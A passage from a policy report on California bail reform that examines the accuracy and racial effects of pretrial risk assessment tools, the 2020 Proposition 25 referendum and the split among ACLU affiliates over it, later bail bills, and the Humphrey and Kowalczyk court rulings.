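The complaint is much stronger for violence. Nearly two thirds of the people flagged in San Francisco had no new violent arrest, even though the study's definition of violence included misdemeanour battery. In the national data that the tool's developer used, only about 8 percent of flagged people had a new violent arrest, compared with about 2 percent of everyone else. The flagged group had more than three times the risk, but about 92 of every 100 people in it had no new violent arrest when released, and a judge who jailed the whole group would have jailed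 them too.

*Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*, a 2025 study by the University of New Mexico Institute for Social Research, similarly found that about 60 percent of people in the highest-risk category had no new arrest of any kind. The tool was also less accurate for violent crime than for its other predictions. This is a serious weakness in California, where the constitution's grounds for refusing bail outside capital cases mostly concern violence.

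### Do scores change what judges do?

The Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) argued that the tools put a "veneer of scientific objectivity" on weak guesses. If so, a high score would probably lead some judges to jail people they would otherwise have released.

San Francisco staff used a local grid to turn the tool's scores into recommendations, and judges' decisions usually matched them. When the recommendation was release, judges released the person by the first arraignment in 70 percent of cases. When it wasn't, they kept the person in jail in 73 percent of cases.

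The San Francisco figures are compatible with the claim that scores lend authority to detention, but they can't establish it. The grid also took account of the charge, and a judge might have reached the same decision from the charge and criminal record alone. A better test would be a randomised trial, in which chance decides whether the judge sees the score.

Black defendants were about three percentage points more likely than white defendants to stay in jail for the whole case. The gap nearly disappeared when Skog and Lacoe compared people with the same scores or the same recommendation. Judges therefore seem to have treated people with the same score alike, but any bias in the records behind the scores could still affect their decisions.

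Researchers disagree about what to do with this evidence. In *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*, Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle announced a statement by 27 researchers, who said technical flaws undermined the tools' accuracy and effectiveness. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* defended the tools against charges of poor accuracy, racial bias and increased detention, and recommended ways to make them support bail reform.

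The best argument for keeping the tools is that judges aren't neutral without them either. The ACLU of Northern California made this point itself when it described racial disparities in money bail. The Judicial Council added that California's constitution requires judges to consider a defendant's criminal record with or without a score. Without the score, judges would still see the same records, and any bias would be harder to measure.

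The Judicial Council of California had its own stake in this because it had backed the 2018 act and run the pilot programme. It also couldn't show that the tools had made decisions fairer, because the pandemic had changed who was arrested and released, and there was too little data from before the pilots. In its final report on the pilots, which assessed 422,151 people, the council said the data suggested an "overall positive impact".

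Some changes can be made without settling the argument about the formula. The council described a 2019 Center for Court Innovation study, which found that relying on risk scores alone would have had unequal effects by race. Releasing everyone with a less serious charge and using scores only for the rest would have eliminated the disparity. The 2018 act did something similar for most misdemeanours. The developer of the Public Safety Assessment has since replaced the grid that San Francisco adopted. The new grid no longer includes "release not recommended", a change close to what the civil rights groups had asked for in 2018. San Francisco was still using the old grid when its study came out in 2021.

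## The 2020 vote on Proposition 25 and what followed

The bail industry began collecting signatures against the 2018 act as soon as Governor Brown signed it. California voters can reject a new state law in a referendum if enough of them sign a petition for one within 90 days. The industry needed 365,880 signatures by 26 November 2018 and handed in 576,822 six days early (Pislar and Puleo, 2020, *California Initiative Review*).

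The referendum qualified for the ballot in January 2019, after officials checked a sample of the signatures. This put the act, which was due to take effect in October 2019, on hold until the November 2020 election. A Yes vote on Proposition 25 would keep the act and end money bail. A No vote would repeal the act and keep money bail, so the bail industry, which had forced the referendum, campaigned for No.

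### The ACLU's answer to the bail industry

The affiliates had opposed the act, and now the bail industry wanted to repeal it. On the day the industry handed in its signatures, Abdi Soltani of the ACLU of Northern California said the ACLU would "never support any effort to keep the predatory bail industry in business". He called any suggestion that the ACLU stood with the industry "patently false".

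When the referendum qualified, the three directors issued a joint statement as the ACLU of California. They said the bail industry had made billions of dollars from people in dire circumstances, and that Californians must reject the "wealth-based, two-tiered system of justice" it wanted to preserve. The directors did not mention in either statement that they had opposed the act, nor did they tell people how to vote. Anyone who read only these two statements would probably have expected the ACLU to campaign for a Yes vote.

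### How the affiliates divided

In September 2020 the ACLU of Southern California recommended a No vote on Proposition 25, to "make sure we end cash bail the right way". It objected that the risk assessment tools were biased and that SB 10 would expand funding for law enforcement and give judges more power to jail people without a conviction. The funding would have depended partly on whether each court hired the county probation department. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that SB 10 would increase state and local pretrial costs, possibly by the mid hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

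The ACLU of Northern California was neutral, although it agreed with much of this criticism. It called SB 10 "deeply flawed" and said the law would perpetuate racial disparities and let judges and pretrial agencies detain "broad categories of people". However, it warned that repeal could make it much harder to pass a later law that ended commercial bail and set up a fair statewide system. It cited "legal and political reasons" but didn't explain them.

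The San Diego and Imperial Counties affiliate was also neutral, concluding in its *Vote for Our Future Voter Hub* that "neither path is just." It said a Yes vote would replace money bail with a system that "perpetuates racism in pretrial detention", while a No vote would keep an unjust system and make money bail harder to eliminate.

All three affiliates wanted to end money bail, and all three thought the replacement would be racially biased. They disagreed mostly about what a No vote would lead to. Southern California wrote as though a better law could follow, while the other two feared that repeal would make one harder to pass.

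Saying that "the ACLU" opposed Proposition 25 is therefore misleading. The Los Angeles Times correctly named the Southern California affiliate, but Knock LA's *Prop 25 is Not Justice* (2020), a left-wing guide, endorsed "the ACLU's statement" that the act would be worse than the bail industry, a position two of the three affiliates hadn't taken. Some of the confusion probably dates from 2018, when all three opposed the bill.

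Silicon Valley De-Bug's *Those Who Fight for Pretrial Justice Say No to Prop 25* (2020) also mentioned the Northern California ACLU as an early supporter of the bill, and told voters that the law had lost the support of its original sponsors. De-Bug and the ACLU no longer supported it, though the Northern California ACLU had become neutral. But Californians for Safety and Justice, another original sponsor, was campaigning for Yes.

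The bail industry campaign's arguments in the official voter guide, the California Secretary of State's *Prop 25*, cite the NAACP and United Latinos Vote but not the ACLU. The campaign's television advertisement featured Alice Huffman, president of the California NAACP, who warned that the measure "replaces bail with computer algorithms", according to KGTV's fact check, *Truth be Told*.

### The campaign

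In the voter guide, the Yes side described the case of Kenneth Humphrey, an elderly man accused of stealing $5 and a bottle of cologne, who spent nearly a year in jail because he couldn't pay bail. It also said that about 46,000 Californians were in jail awaiting trial or sentencing because they couldn't afford bail. That number seems too high because it is close to the total number of people awaiting trial or sentencing, some of whom were in jail for other reasons.

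The Public Policy Institute of California didn't take a side, but its estimates, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California voters to decide whether to end cash bail system*, made a better case for the act. Using 2015 data, the institute calculated that about 142,500 people arrested for misdemeanours, or 39.6 percent, would have gone home within 12 hours instead of staying in jail or leaving only after two days. About 3,000 people accused of felonies would have been worse off, because they had paid bail within a few hours and would instead have had to wait up to 36 hours for a risk assessment.

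Many reform groups nevertheless expected the act to put more people in jail. The institute's numbers cover the first days after arrest, while the reformers were mostly worried about detention until trial. That is much harder to forecast because it depends on what prosecutors and judges do. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected jail populations to fall overall but said some people who would have paid bail could end up in jail until trial.

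De-Bug gave an example of how the act could go wrong even before arraignment. Two roommates argue over beer, and one throws a bottle at the other. The thrower goes home if the police call it a misdemeanour, but stays in jail, even with a low risk score, if they make the arrest for felony assault with a deadly weapon. The risk score was supposed to replace such crude judgements, but under the act a police officer's choice of charge could override it.

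The No side also included more than two dozen sheriffs, who feared that the act would release too many people. They and the reform groups drew opposite conclusions from the emergency order that set bail at $0 for many offences during the pandemic. Orange County's sheriff, Don Barnes, said that 31 percent of the people released there under the order had committed new crimes. JusticeLA, a coalition whose statement Human Rights Watch (2020) published, said the order had shown that jailing fewer people doesn't increase crime. Barnes's figure doesn't settle the disagreement, because it includes no comparison with people released on ordinary bail. The Yes side replied that the emergency order had nothing to do with Proposition 25.

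JusticeLA wanted to end money bail too, but it called giving law enforcement more power and money "not a deal we are willing to make". The Bail Project, a charity that pays people's bail, also opposed the measure.

By September 2020 the Yes side had raised about $8.3 million and the bail industry had put in $9 million, according to the Los Angeles Times. Steve Ballmer, the former head of Microsoft, and his wife Connie each gave the Yes side $2.5 million. John Arnold, whose foundation had developed the Public Safety Assessment, gave $1.5 million. IVN reported that the American Bail Coalition, a trade association, had organised the No committee, and that the committee's ten largest donors up to June were all bail businesses, their owners, or companies that served or insured them.

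### The result and the reasons for it

Voters rejected the act by 9,358,226 votes to 7,232,380, or 56.41 percent to 43.59 percent.

A year earlier, a poll for the Los Angeles Times had found 39 percent of likely voters in favour of keeping the law, 32 percent against and 29 percent undecided. If the poll was right, most of the undecided voters ended up voting No, but it doesn't show what persuaded them. Greenwald, in *Bail Reform Efforts Become a Two-Year Bill*, wrote that the reformers' opposition had ensured the defeat. For that to be true, the reformers would have to have moved about 1.06 million people, or 6 percent of those who voted on the measure, from Yes to No. This is possible, but the opposition from law enforcement or the industry's advertising could have mattered more than the split on the left.

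When voters rejected Proposition 25, they probably weren't just demanding harsher treatment of people accused of crimes. KQED reported that in the same election they also rejected Proposition 20, which would have made it easier to jail people for theft and harder for many prisoners to get parole.

### Risk tools survived the vote

The ACLU of Southern California had told people to vote No to "prevent the use of racist algorithms". A No vote couldn't do this, because most California courts and counties already used risk tools, as the Legislative Analyst's Office explained in its voter guide, and the referendum didn't require them to stop. Repeal did prevent the act from giving the tools' labels legal force statewide, so no state law now keeps a person in jail until arraignment for being "high risk".

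The state was also paying for more risk assessment. In 2019, while the act was on hold, lawmakers gave the Judicial Council $75 million for pilot programmes in 16 courts, partly to validate risk tools and expand their use. In 2021, the year after the vote, they added permanent funding for pretrial programmes in every court, according to the Assembly Committee on Public Safety's *SB 562* (2026), an analysis of a later bail bill. Fourteen of the 16 pilots also used the money to set up text and phone reminders of court dates, and early data showed a significant increase in attendance.

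All three California ACLU affiliates had criticised risk assessment and wanted to eliminate commercial bail, but after the vote, risk assessment continued to spread and commercial bail remained in place.

### Smaller and smaller bills

Hertzberg introduced a new bill, SB 262, less than three months after the election. This time he left money bail in place but proposed a statewide bail schedule that took account of people's finances. The Senate passed it 30 to 9 in May 2021, according to LegiScan's *CA SB262*. It ran into trouble in the Assembly, and Hertzberg gave up on it for the year in September. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Latest California bail reform effort dies for this year* (2021) reported that he partly blamed the case of a parolee who was released without bail and then arrested for a killing.

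A much weaker version came to a vote at the end of August 2022 and failed. KTVU's *California stalls scaled down bail reform after year's delay* (2022) reported that it fell seven votes short of the 41 it needed, although LegiScan lists only 32 votes in favour, which is nine short. The Judicial Council of California, which had supported the 2018 act, was neutral.

| Proposal | Main change | What happened |
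|---|---|---|
| 2018 act | Abolish money bail | Repealed by voters in 2020 |
| SB 262, 2021 version | Statewide bail schedule that considers people's finances | Stalled in the Assembly |
| SB 262, 2022 version | Partial refund of the bail fee if charges are dropped or not filed within 60 days of arrest; no charges for ankle monitors and similar conditions | Failed in the Assembly |
| SB 562, 2025–26 | Partial refund if charges are dropped or not filed within 21 days | In the Assembly Appropriations Committee in June 2026 |

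Even SB 562 would help only a few people. Suppose someone pays a $2,000 fee for a $20,000 bond, and the prosecutor never files charges. Under the version before the Assembly's public safety committee in June 2026, the bail agent could keep 2 percent of the bond, or $400, plus the tax on the fee, about $48. The person would get back roughly $1,550. The bill would do nothing for someone who couldn't raise the $2,000.

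This record mostly supports the warning from the two neutral affiliates. Opponents used the 2020 vote against later bills. Grimes (2022) complained in *Sen. Hertzberg Warned He Would Bring the Zero-Bail Bill Back* that voters had already rejected "zero bail". That was a poor description of Proposition 25, since many of the groups that campaigned against it wanted to end money bail, but it was convenient for opponents of SB 262.

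Reformers also faced obstacles other than the referendum. The 2018 act had passed the Assembly with one vote to spare, and the killing in 2021 would have hurt any bail bill. The No vote did more harm by forcing reformers to start again. If the act had survived, it would have ended money bail, and they could have worked on narrowing the rules for detention. That might have been difficult too, but the bail industry would have had much less money to fight them with.

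Greenwald named three co-sponsors of SB 262: Californians for Safety and Justice, the Western Center on Law and Poverty and the Anti-Recidivism Coalition. People from the first two had signed the Yes side's arguments in the voter guide. The ACLU, a sponsor of the original SB 10, was not among the three.

### What the courts did instead

Reformers did much better in court. In 2018 a state appeals court ruled that Kenneth Humphrey was in jail only because he was poor. In March 2021 the California Supreme Court agreed, in *In re Humphrey*, that judges can't hold people just because they can't afford bail. A judge must first consider conditions that don't involve money, such as electronic monitoring or regular check-ins. If the judge still thinks bail is necessary, he or she must take into account what the person can pay when setting the amount.

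But the court didn't decide whether judges could refuse bail outside the cases listed in section 12 of the constitution. A judge who could no longer set bail at an impossible sum might refuse it instead. Virani (2023), of the UCLA School of Law, argued in a brief to the Supreme Court that this was happening, with more orders to hold people without bail since *Humphrey*, and that judges were ignoring people's ability to pay.

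*In re Kowalczyk*, in which a judge had refused bail to the man with the six credit cards, closed this gap. In 2022 an appeals court decided that bail didn't have to be affordable. In the ACLU of Northern California's *Amicus Letter in Support of Petition for Review in In re Kowalczyk* (2023), the Northern and Southern California affiliates and public defenders asked the Supreme Court to review that decision. They warned that it let judges detain people by deliberately setting bail they couldn't pay. Both affiliates then supported Kowalczyk in the Supreme Court, as did Human Rights Watch and Silicon Valley De-Bug. The affiliates had disagreed about Proposition 25, but they had always agreed about judges' power to detain people, which was the issue in this case.

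The Marshall Project (2026) reported that Kowalczyk scored in the highest-risk category on the pretrial risk assessment. Under the 2018 act, he would have stayed in jail until arraignment because of that rating, and the prosecutor could have asked to hold him longer. Since the April 2026 ruling, a judge cannot refuse bail based on a risk score alone.

The ACLU had sponsored almost the same rules in the 2017 bill, which limited detention to section 12 cases and allowed bail only as an affordable last resort. In this sense the ACLU of Southern California was right that California could do better than the 2018 act. But the No vote probably didn't help. *Humphrey* began before the act passed, and section 12 would also have limited judges' power under the act. The court could have read section 12 the same way if the Yes side had won.

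Lawyers on both sides expect the ruling to have some effect, and it may already have had some. The San Francisco Public Defender's Office (2026) said in May that the ruling made the continued detention of many of its clients unlawful. In August the city's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, complained that the ruling could free more people accused of nonviolent crimes. Jenkins's example, in ABC7 San Francisco's *CA ruling making it difficult to keep repeat nonviolent offenders in custody* (2026), was a man accused of torturing a kitten, who missed court after his release.

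Justice Groban had answered this kind of objection in a separate opinion in *Kowalczyk*, writing that judges can order home detention or GPS monitoring, take away travel documents, and issue a warrant if someone doesn't appear. Courts can also send reminders or pay for transport. None of this guarantees that a person will return to court, and Groban accepted that presuming people innocent means accepting some risk.

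Justice Wiley, an appeals court judge whom the Chief Justice had assigned to the case, thought judges were poorly suited to designing a bail system one case at a time because they can't fund more pretrial services or investigate how other states handle bail. Wiley hoped the legislature and governor would take over.

### The first two days

The rulings haven't closed one large gap. Each county still has a bail schedule based only on the charge, as the Assembly committee's analysis confirmed in June 2026, so people with money can still buy their release before they see a judge. People without it may have to wait for arraignment, and a judge doesn't have to ask what they can afford until then.

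The 2018 act would have made its clearest improvement here, by sending most people accused of misdemeanours home within 12 hours.
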